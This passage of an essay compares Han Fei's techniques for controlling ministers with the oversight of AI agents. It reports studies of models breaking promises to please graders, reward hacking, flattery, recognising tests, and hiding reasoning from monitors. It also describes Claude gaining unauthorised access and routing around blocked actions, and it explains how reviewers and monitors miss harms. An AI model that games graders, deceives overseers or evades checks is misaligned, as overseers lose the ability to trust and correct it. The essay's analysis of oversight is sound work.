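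The most worrying result comes from a test of honesty in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. After reading documents saying that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late version of o3 broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks, it did so 9 per cent of the time. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before reading any documents, so its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An experiment with falsified regulatory reports produced a similar pattern.

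The models Redwood trained to cheat were also more sensitive to the grader. In short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests the cheating models had learned something broader than one way to cheat.

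The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from one run of one model family, on mostly short tasks. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. But when Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, it usually identified the right one, though it did less well with the model trained to please users. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow the grader, but they don't show how strongly a finished product with safety training would follow it.

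Han Fei wanted ministers who paid close attention to what brought rewards, so he might have been quite satisfied with the late version of o3. In his system the master is also the grader, so a minister who pleases the grader pleases the master. In AI training the grader is often a program that stands in for people and captures their wishes imperfectly. Han Fei's advice to hide one's preferences helps little here, because the model learns something about the grader's preferences from every score.

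The results also weaken an earlier objection to the analogy, that an AI agent may have no motive for reward to influence. Training can apparently create something that functions like a motive to please whatever the model believes is grading it, but that may not be the insurer. An agent may pass its acceptance tests because it recognises them as tests, so the insurer should make them look as much like ordinary claims as possible.

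### Means and delayed harm

In the experiment with the file-editing tool, a model could break its promise and still hand in code that worked perfectly. An employee would discover the broken promise only by checking which tools the model had used. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish checking outcomes from monitoring the process, which covers the agent's intermediate steps, methods and use of resources. Monitoring the process takes more resources, but they consider it essential for tasks that are long or critical, or where the means matter as much as the end. The insurer can prepare for it by listing forbidden means in the plan, such as reading the hidden claims or using another employee's login, and by keeping a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter.

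Finished work can contain flaws that cause harm only later. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a malicious agent could complete a task properly while planting a hidden weakness for someone to exploit later. The work would pass its acceptance tests because everything they cover would function. Honest mistakes can stay hidden in the same way. A minister might repair Goldin's bridge on time and within budget, using weak timber that looks sound, and collect his reward years before a flood carries the bridge away.

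Tomašev and colleagues propose a deposit that the agent can lose if the client successfully challenges the work within a set period after the task closes. Errors found after that period would still damage the agent's reputation. This gives the company behind an agent a reason to care about later failures, but the period has to be long enough for the harm to appear. Suppose the insurer asks its claims agent to reduce the average injury payout by 5 per cent without an increase in complaints during the next month. The agent might succeed by persuading people to settle before they know how long their treatment will last. Some of them will run out of money a year later, and by then the insurer may have let the agent settle larger claims because of its good results in the first month.

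## Getting reports that subordinates have not shaped

Matching results with promises works only if the ruler knows what the results were. A king who lives deep in his palace never sees the bridge or the granary, and hears about them from the officials he has to judge. Pines considers this a central difficulty of Han Fei's system, because the ruler needs independent information about his ministers and Han Fei doesn't explain who besides them could supply it. Shen Buhai had already warned, in a fragment quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the ruler's true enemy is a minister who takes over the state by "limiting what the ruler sees and restricting what the ruler hears".

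Han Fei knew that a ruler could not escape his ministers' influence by inspecting things in person. In chapter 6 he warns that ministers embellish whatever the ruler looks at or listens to, and talk at length if he relies on his own reasoning. He recommends laws and methods instead. Pines objects that somebody still has to tell the ruler whether a minister has kept to the law. He suspects Han Fei left this gap on purpose, because his real aim was to keep the ruler out of daily government.

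Han Fei offers part of an answer in chapter 14. He praises the ruler who gives everyone in the realm a reason to see and hear for him, and he approves of Shang Yang's rewards for people who denounced crimes. An informer who profits from exposing a false report has no reason to protect the man who wrote it. But he may also profit from a false accusation, so the ruler still has to find out who is telling the truth.

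The insurer's computers log what its claims agent does, but nobody has time to read millions of log entries. Managers instead read summaries written by the agent or another AI system.

### The king who liked slim waists

Chapter 7 of the *Han Feizi* contains Han Fei's best-known example of a ruler revealing a preference. King Ling of Chu liked slim waists, and many people in his state starved themselves. In the *Mozi*, a book from a rival school, his courtiers ate one meal a day, held their breath to fasten their belts and leaned on walls to stand up. People dieted because they saw what pleased the king, without any order from him, and he could no longer tell who was naturally slim.

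Other rulers in the chapter suffered more for their tastes. Duke Huan of Qi loved unusual food, so his cook steamed his own son's head and served it to the duke, and later helped to take over his authority. King Zikuai of Yan admired men worthy enough to refuse a throne, so his minister Zizhi pretended to be one, then took the state when the king offered it. Admiring virtue was no safer than having other tastes, because a minister can fake virtue too.

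Concealment has a limit that Han Fei does not discuss. A published standard reveals a preference, so a state that rewards grain shows that it wants grain. The ruler can hide only what goes beyond the standards, such as which minister he likes or what answer he hopes to hear. Even these preferences become harder to hide over a long reign, because his ministers can study whom he has rewarded.

The insurer likewise has to tell its agent what it wants, or the agent will be useless. But a manager can avoid hinting at the answer by asking "Is this garage's bill reasonable?" instead of "This bill looks inflated, doesn't it?"

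### Models that agree with their users

Training on users' preferences can have a similar effect on an AI model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users, and OpenAI had released it even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

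*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues, measured flattery in 11 leading models by comparing their responses with people's. The models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did, even when a user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, flattering answers about a personal conflict left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated these answers as better and trusted the model more. Newer models may flatter less, but a developer that trains on users' ratings still risks rewarding flattery.

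The insurer can test its own agent for this by giving it the same 200 claims twice, once with a note that the manager suspects fraud and once with a note that she thinks the claim is genuine. If 30 verdicts change, up to 15 per cent of the agent's verdicts may depend on the manager's stated view. Some verdicts might change by chance, so the insurer should also run the claims twice with no note and compare how many change.

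### The seven techniques

Chapter 30 of the *Han Feizi* lists seven techniques for handling ministers. The ruler should compare what different people tell him, punish without fail, reward reliably, and listen to people one at a time. He should also issue puzzling orders, ask questions he already knows the answers to, and say the opposite of what he means. Apart from punishment and reward, the techniques are meant to show him whether his ministers are honest.

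Comparing reports helps only if the sources are independent. In one of Han Fei's stories, Duke Ai of Lu complains that he consults the whole state and still governs badly. Confucius explains that all the ministers of Lu repeat the line of one powerful family, so the duke is hearing a single opinion many times. In another story, all the advisers of a king of Wei support a doubtful plan. The philosopher Hui Shi tells the king that he has lost half of them, because a doubtful plan should divide people about evenly.

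Han Fei illustrates separate listening with an orchestra. King Xuan of Qi liked to hear 300 reed-organ players perform together, and a man who couldn't play drew a salary by sitting among them. The next king preferred solos, and the man ran away. In chapter 5, Han Fei goes further and tells the ruler not to let officials talk to each other. This makes it harder for them to agree on a false story, but it also makes it harder for them to coordinate their work, such as building a road and a bridge that have to meet.

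Han Fei's advice to listen without comment also has a drawback. A silent ruler gives a minister no reactions to adjust his story to, but the minister can still rehearse a speech, and questions are often the best way to find out what he left out. Silence therefore makes more sense at the start of a hearing than throughout.

Some of the questions in chapter 30 are traps. Marquis Zhao, who punished the keeper of the hat, once clenched his fist, pretended to have lost a fingernail and demanded that his attendants find it. One cut off his own nail and presented it. Zizhi, the minister who took the throne of Yan, asked his attendants whether a white horse had just gone out of the gate, though none had. Most said they had seen nothing, but one man ran out to look and came back saying he had seen it.

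These are good tests of flattery, because the questioner knows the true answer and the flatterer assumes the questioner doesn't. But they catch small lies, and a minister planning a coup might well have told the truth about the horse. Traps also work less well once people have heard about them. Han Fei might not have minded, since officials who suspect a trap in every question have a reason to behave well all the time. But perhaps it should have worried him that Zizhi asked the question about the horse, because this shows that a usurper can use the techniques as well as a king can.

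### Public rules and secret tests

Traps need secrecy, which is hard to reconcile with Han Fei's published laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the scholar Song Hongbing thinks Han Fei saw court politics as too dirty a struggle for fair and open rules to work there.

AI developers similarly keep some methods public and others secret. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave, but developers keep some tests private, partly because models learn from enormous amounts of text. If a test gets into that text, a good score may only show that the model has seen the answers. Even with private tests, a developer may train a model on tasks that resemble them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has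 simply taught the models to game them.

Keeping a test secret is different from deceiving the model. The insurer can mix claims with known answers into the agent's ordinary work without lying, but it would be lying if it told the agent that real payments were only simulated. Developers need some deception, because they can't give a model a real chance to do something catastrophic to see whether it would. Anthropic's constitution for Claude acknowledges this conflict between being honest with Claude and testing it in artificial situations.

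Deceiving a model is a problem partly because it weakens the model's trust in its developer. If the developer has often shown it staged emergencies and invented messages from staff, the model has less reason to believe a real message telling it to stop. It may also mistake a real situation for a staged one, with worse results.

A model can cause harm when it has false information about where it is running. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. The false statement was unintentional, but it removed an important reason for Claude to hold back.

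The insurer can avoid most of these problems by using claims with known answers and not lying to the agent about them. It could even tell the agent that such claims exist but not identify them, which would keep Han Fei's secrecy without his confusing edicts.

### Models that recognise tests

A secret test loses much of its value if the model can recognise it. In a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Their results imply that, given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

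Recognising a test can change what a model does, though it need not. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence of such a change in 2025, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also wrote more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real work, though the experiments do not establish how much.

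This problem has persisted in later models. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and was concerned that the model's ability to recognize tests weakened Anthropic's alignment results. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

Han Fei's officials behave well because they can't tell a trap from an ordinary question. An AI model that always suspected a test might also behave well, unless it concluded that nothing it did had real consequences. The greater danger is a model that can reliably tell tests from real work, because its test results would then show only how it behaves when tested. More realistic tests help, but the gain can disappear if the model gets better at recognising them.

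### How much written reasoning reveals

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A king would have greatly valued such a record of a minister's thoughts. But a model's written reasoning is also a subordinate's report, and it can leave out important factors in the model's decision.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In the other cases, a manager reading the explanation would have found a plausible argument but no mention of the hint that changed the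 answer.

Written reasoning still has some use despite these results. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may need to work through a long and difficult plan in writing. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, also from 2025, by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that an AI monitor caught about 95 per cent of a model's cheating on coding tasks when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 60 per cent when it saw only the actions.

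Baker and colleagues also found that when they penalised the model in training for reasoning about cheating, it often continued to cheat but stopped writing about it. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the written reasoning that the monitor reads out of grading, but they don't always manage it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

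The 2025 experiments used models that are now old. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute draws on its pre-release tests of models and reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The insurer can still look for problems in its agent's reasoning, but it should not treat clean reasoning as proof that there are none.

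### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers assess their own models, so anyone who reads these assessments is in much the same position as Han Fei's ruler. Anthropic published its latest risk report on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to low, from very low in February.

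Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that estimate for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so the risk may not stay low as models improve.

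Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

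METR depended on Anthropic for this review. It worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. Anthropic removed nothing and METR did not change any conclusions, which makes the criticism more credible. But METR had no evidence of its own from inside the company against which to check Anthropic's account.

Giving an evaluator more access does not always mean that the public learns more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had a high level of access and could freely share its main conclusions about risk.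 But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop from judgements that outsiders cannot examine.

### When AI checks AI

AISI says that one frontier AI agent typically monitors another, reading both its actions and its reasoning. Developers have little choice, given the amount of material. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic first used an AI agent to search for transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and scanned about 141,000 of them. The search missed some. Preparing material to share with METR, an outside reader, led Anthropic to find the missing transcripts, which included a fourth incident.

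Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

This is useful evidence, but four cases are few. If detections are independent, a reviewer that misses one serious incident in five would still find all four about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). With 95 per cent confidence, finding all four excludes only detection rates below about 47 per cent. The known incidents also all came from tests built by one partner, so they are a poor guide to whether Claude would notice a different kind.

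Anthropic's risk report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. Claude may notice weaknesses in the argument, but its opinion cannot settle whether Claude is trustworthy.

Adding more AI reviewers helps only as far as they make different mistakes. Suppose the insurer's agent makes 1,000 bad payments a year, and each of two reviewers misses a share *q* of them. If *r* is the correlation between their misses, both will miss a share of *q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*). With *q* at 10 per cent and no correlation, 10 bad payments get past both reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, 55 do. If the reviewers always miss the same payments, 100 get past both, as many as would get past one reviewer alone.

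Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were especially similar, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges tend to favour models similar to themselves. A reviewer from another developer is probably still better than a copy of the agent, but the insurer should not assume that it is independent.

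Han Fei could expect ministers to expose rivals whose jobs they wanted, and he worried mainly that they would form cliques instead. Copies of one model may give the same wrong answer without communicating, so keeping them apart, as Han Fei would keep officials apart, does not make them independent. A developer could try to recreate rivalry by training one model to find another's mistakes. This might make the reviewer more thorough, but it would not help with mistakes that neither model can recognise.

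The insurer can at least measure how often the reviewers miss the same errors. Employees could prepare 100 claims that contain known errors, mix them with ordinary ones and record which errors each reviewer catches. If one reviewer misses ten and a second misses nine of the same ten, the second reviewer catches only one error that the first missed.

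## Choosing what the person in charge should review

Even if every report were honest, a king would still have too many to read. In chapter 6 of the Han Feizi, a ruler who tries to check all his offices himself finds "the day too short and his energies insufficient". Han Fei again recommends relying on law, which he says left the kings of old with time to spare.

Even with good laws, a ruler must still compare each minister's results with his promises, and Han Fei doesn't explain which comparisons to skip when there are too many. Perhaps he saw no need to, since a king had a limited number of ministers, but a company can start hundreds of AI agents in a morning.

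### Two emperors and their paperwork

In 1380 the Hongwu emperor, who had founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, executed his chancellor (chief minister) for plotting against him, abolished the post, and made the ministries report directly to him. According to the *Ming Veritable Records*, the dynasty's official chronicle, he received 1,660 memorials (written reports and requests) in eight days in 1384. They raised 3,391 separate matters, or about 424 a day. If he worked twelve hours a day and did nothing else, he had about 100 seconds for each.

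The arrangement did protect him from powerful chancellors, and he ruled until he died in 1398. But it depended on an exceptionally hard-working emperor, whereas Han Fei wanted a system that an average ruler could run. Later Ming emperors had secretaries draft their replies.

Sima Qian records an argument for leaving details to the officials responsible for them. Emperor Wen of Han, who came to the throne in 180 BCE, asked one of his two chancellors how many legal cases the empire decided in a year, and how much money and grain the state took in and spent. The chancellor didn't know. The emperor then asked the other chancellor, Chen Ping, who said that the commandant of justice could answer the first question and the official in charge of grain and money could answer the second. When the emperor asked what a chancellor was for, Chen Ping said that his duties included making sure that every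 official did his own job. The emperor was pleased with this answer.

Chen Ping was right that a chancellor does not need to memorize such figures, but his answer also excused him if he did not know them. He could hardly tell whether the commandant of justice was doing his job without some idea of how many cases to expect. The manager of the insurer's claims agent can likewise leave the details of each claim to the records, but she needs to know a few figures, such as the average payout or the share of claims the agent refuses, well enough to notice when one looks wrong.

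### Thirty thousand actions a day

One person can check only a small part of the agents' work. Suppose the insurer's agents complete 200 runs a day, each run being one task from start to finish, and each run takes 150 actions, such as opening a file or sending an email. Checking all 30,000 actions at ten seconds each would take 83 hours, which is more work than ten people could do in an eight-hour day.

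If the manager checks a random 1 per cent instead, she looks at 300 actions and finishes in 50 minutes. But a single bad action has only a 1 per cent chance of being checked. If a run contains 100 bad actions, she will see at least one of them about 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and she still has to recognise it. Random checks are better at finding mistakes that keep happening, though they can be slow. If the agent makes the same mistake once a day, she will need 69 working days to have an even chance of seeing it.

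She could spend the same 50 minutes reading two complete runs. This would give her more context, which she may need because harmful actions can look ordinary on their own. Opening a customer's medical file and sending an email are both normal, but emailing the file to the wrong person is a serious mistake. However, she would have only a 1 per cent chance of picking the run with 100 bad actions.

A third possibility is for software to flag 150 suspicious actions, which would take her five hours to review at two minutes each. If the software misses 30 per cent of bad actions, she can't catch more than 70 per cent of them, however carefully she works. She should also set aside some time to review a random sample of the actions it did not flag, because otherwise she won't find out what it misses.

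The insurer could also choose which actions to review by how much harm they could do, rather than by how suspicious they look. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 per cent of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, the insurer would have 240 irreversible actions a day, and checking them for two minutes each would take eight hours. The insurer's true number would probably be higher, because its agents send letters and pay out money, while about half of the actions Anthropic studied were in software engineering, where people can undo most mistakes.

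### How people supervise agents now

Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for all actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

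Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the time Claude works before it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, so more automatic approval does not have to mean less oversight.

That is plausible, but less reassuring given why users interrupt. They did so to correct Claude or give it missing technical context in only 32 per cent of cases. In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct Claude or add context in only about 3 per cent of turns. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

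Harder tasks seem to get less supervision from people. Among the agents that Anthropic's customers built, a person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, since Claude classified the actions and sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when there was none. Complex tasks aren't always dangerous, but they give an agent more opportunities to make a mistake that its user won't notice.

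The agent can make up for some of this by asking questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it did so more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35 per cent were to offer a choice between approaches and 11 per cent were to get approval. Stopping to ask saves the manager a lot of watching. But Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments, and an agent that doesn't realise it has misunderstood a claim has no reason to ask about it.

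People look at some requests much more critically than others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to take a single action, but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents. Most single actions are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. They may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they have found a danger in it. Still, users seem to think about the substance of a plan when they are given one.

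Many users don't want the individual requests. Anthropic found that 62 per cent had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### Whether reviewers notice a dangerous action

Anthropic also ran an experiment to see whether people would stop a dangerous action. A research company hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. At ten seconds per request, the insurer's manager would reach her fiftieth in just over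 eight minutes.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks Claude's actions and blocks those it considers too risky. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. It allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. Adding a reviewer like these testers would therefore raise a company's detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, and only if the reviewer read every request.

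The testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own work, because they had nothing to lose in a test environment. Anthropic also sells the product that did well. Commenting on the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people get tired of confirming things and that auto mode is the better option. But he points out that it still lets 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He worries most about attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. The insurer therefore still needs the limits in the agent's mandate, even with a reviewer in place.

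Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced ones, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Fewer requests alone would not have solved this problem, because the radiologists were not tired of approving them. One remedy might be for the insurer's staff to write down their own view of a disputed injury before they see the agent's.

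Automated checks can greatly reduce the number of requests that reach a person. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its automated reviewer blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and that about 7 per cent of chats involve at least one interruption to the user. If the insurer's runs were interrupted at the same rate, about 14 of its 200 runs a day would need a person's attention. However, neither figure measures how many harmful actions the reviewer allows.

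When an action is blocked, both companies' agents usually look for another way to do the task. This saves the user time, but it can also encourage the persistence that led Claude to work around restrictions on real websites. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier stopped it. Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The insurer could use a similar rule, since an agent that is blocked repeatedly may have misunderstood its task.

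### Dividing the manager's day

The table compares ways to supervise the 200 daily runs. The times are illustrative, based on three minutes to read a plan, two to review a flagged action or a finished result, and five to answer a question from the agent, with one run in ten producing a question.

| What the manager reviews | Time per day | Can she prevent harm? | What she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
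| Every action, before it happens | 83 hours | Yes | A dangerous action among hundreds of routine ones |
| Every plan | 10 hours | Yes, if the plan reveals the danger | Actions that depart from the plan |
| Flagged actions | 5 hours | Yes, if they wait for her | Anything the software fails to flag |
| The agent's questions | 1 hour 40 minutes | Yes | Mistakes the agent doesn't notice or admit |
| A random 1 per cent of past actions | 50 minutes | Only future harm | Rare mistakes |
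| The result of every run | 6 hours 40 minutes | Only if she can reverse the result in time | Bad methods and delayed harm |

Approving every action is the worst choice here. It takes the most time, and the experiment suggests that people do it badly. The manager can combine the other methods, because they miss different problems. She might read 20 plans for unusual or expensive tasks, check 60 flagged actions, answer the agent's 20 questions and look at the random sample. This would take five and a half hours, leaving time to investigate what she finds.

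The insurer should use a system outside the agent to decide which plans are unusual, based on fixed criteria such as the amount of money involved. If the agent decides, it can avoid review by describing its tasks as routine. The insurer should flag actions the same way, including every payment above a certain size, even when the software detects nothing wrong with it.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards also requires someone whose job is to do it. A complete record of the agent's mistakes does little good if they end up where nobody reads them, as Claude's false police tip did.

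### Longer tasks

The manager's workload also depends on how much work an agent can do before it hands anything over. METR measures this by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, which are largely in software and have answers that a machine can check.

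Suppose reviewing work takes a tenth as long as doing it. A manager then needs 6 minutes to review an hour-long task, but 2.7 hours to review a 27-hour one. She has to review the longer task carefully, since by METR's definition the model fails about half of the tasks at that length. Approving the plan becomes more valuable as tasks get longer, because a misunderstanding at the start can waste more work. She should probably ask for intermediate results as well.

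The rate of growth is better established than the exact task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for more uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applies to the 27-hour figure, the true length could be from 12 to 62 hours.

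Ordinary work may also be harder for agents than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time was 33 times longer than the length at OpenAI and 41 times longer than that at Google. The insurer should therefore use its own records to decide how long its agents can work before someone checks the results.

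People are still better than AI models at deciding what to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent may soon be able to process a week's claims without help, but on this evidence the insurer shouldn't let it choose the tests used to judge its work.

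### What the EU and Singapore ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, override or ignore its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as the radiologists did. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Under Article 26, companies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

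The Act does not generally require a person to approve every action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Anthropic argues that rules should not require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anything safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its experiment with the testers supports it.

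Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the human oversight duties for the Annex III uses did not change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU mostly gave itself more time and left the Act's excessive demands in place.

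Many agents will fall outside these rules even then. Annex III includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but an agent that pays for car repairs would probably not count as high-risk, so the insurer would have to decide how closely to supervise it.

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, released by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, gives more specific advice. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deploying it, then define significant checkpoints at which a person must give approval, for example before an irreversible action. The framework also warns about automation bias, so organisations should not assume that a checkpoint works just because a person has to approve the action. The insurer can test its own checkpoints much as Anthropic did, by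 occasionally replacing a real request with a dangerous one that can't do any damage and counting how often its staff refuse it.

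## How power passes to subordinates while the ruler keeps the title

Han Fei also worried about rulers losing power in small steps. A reviewer can catch one dangerous request because it differs from the requests around it, but none of these steps stands out. In chapter 6 of the *Han Feizi*, ministers encroach on the ruler's rights as gradually as a landscape changes around a traveller. The ruler ends up facing east where he once faced west, without knowing that he has turned. The kings of old therefore set up south-pointing markers to work out where the sun rose and set.

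Han Fei treats the law as the marker for judging ministers' conduct, and he wants them to stay within it even in small things. If a ruler excuses one harmless exception, he may compare the next with that exception instead of with the law, and each will seem as harmless as the last.

### Five ways to block a ruler

Chapter 5 describes five ways ministers can take power from a ruler. If they shut him out, he keeps his position but can't use it, because he no longer knows what is going on. If they control the state's wealth, he has nothing to give, and if they issue orders as they please, he no longer commands. When they do good deeds in their own name, such as giving grain to the hungry, the people thank them and the ruler loses his reputation for enlightenment. Once they have drawn the officials into their cliques, he has no supporters left.

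Of the two handles, only reward depends directly on wealth. The other blocks take away what a ruler needs to use either handle, such as information and people who will obey him. The blocks can also reinforce one another. A minister who controls the reports can hide what he spends on followers who will write more of the reports.

### Zhao Gao and the Second Emperor

The best-known example comes from Qin, whose king had admired Han Fei's essays. He finished conquering the other states in 221 BCE, became the First Emperor, and died on a journey in 210. Sima Qian tells what followed in the *Shiji*, his history of China. Much of the story is in *Li Ssu*, which translates extracts from the *Shiji*'s biography of the chancellor Li Si.

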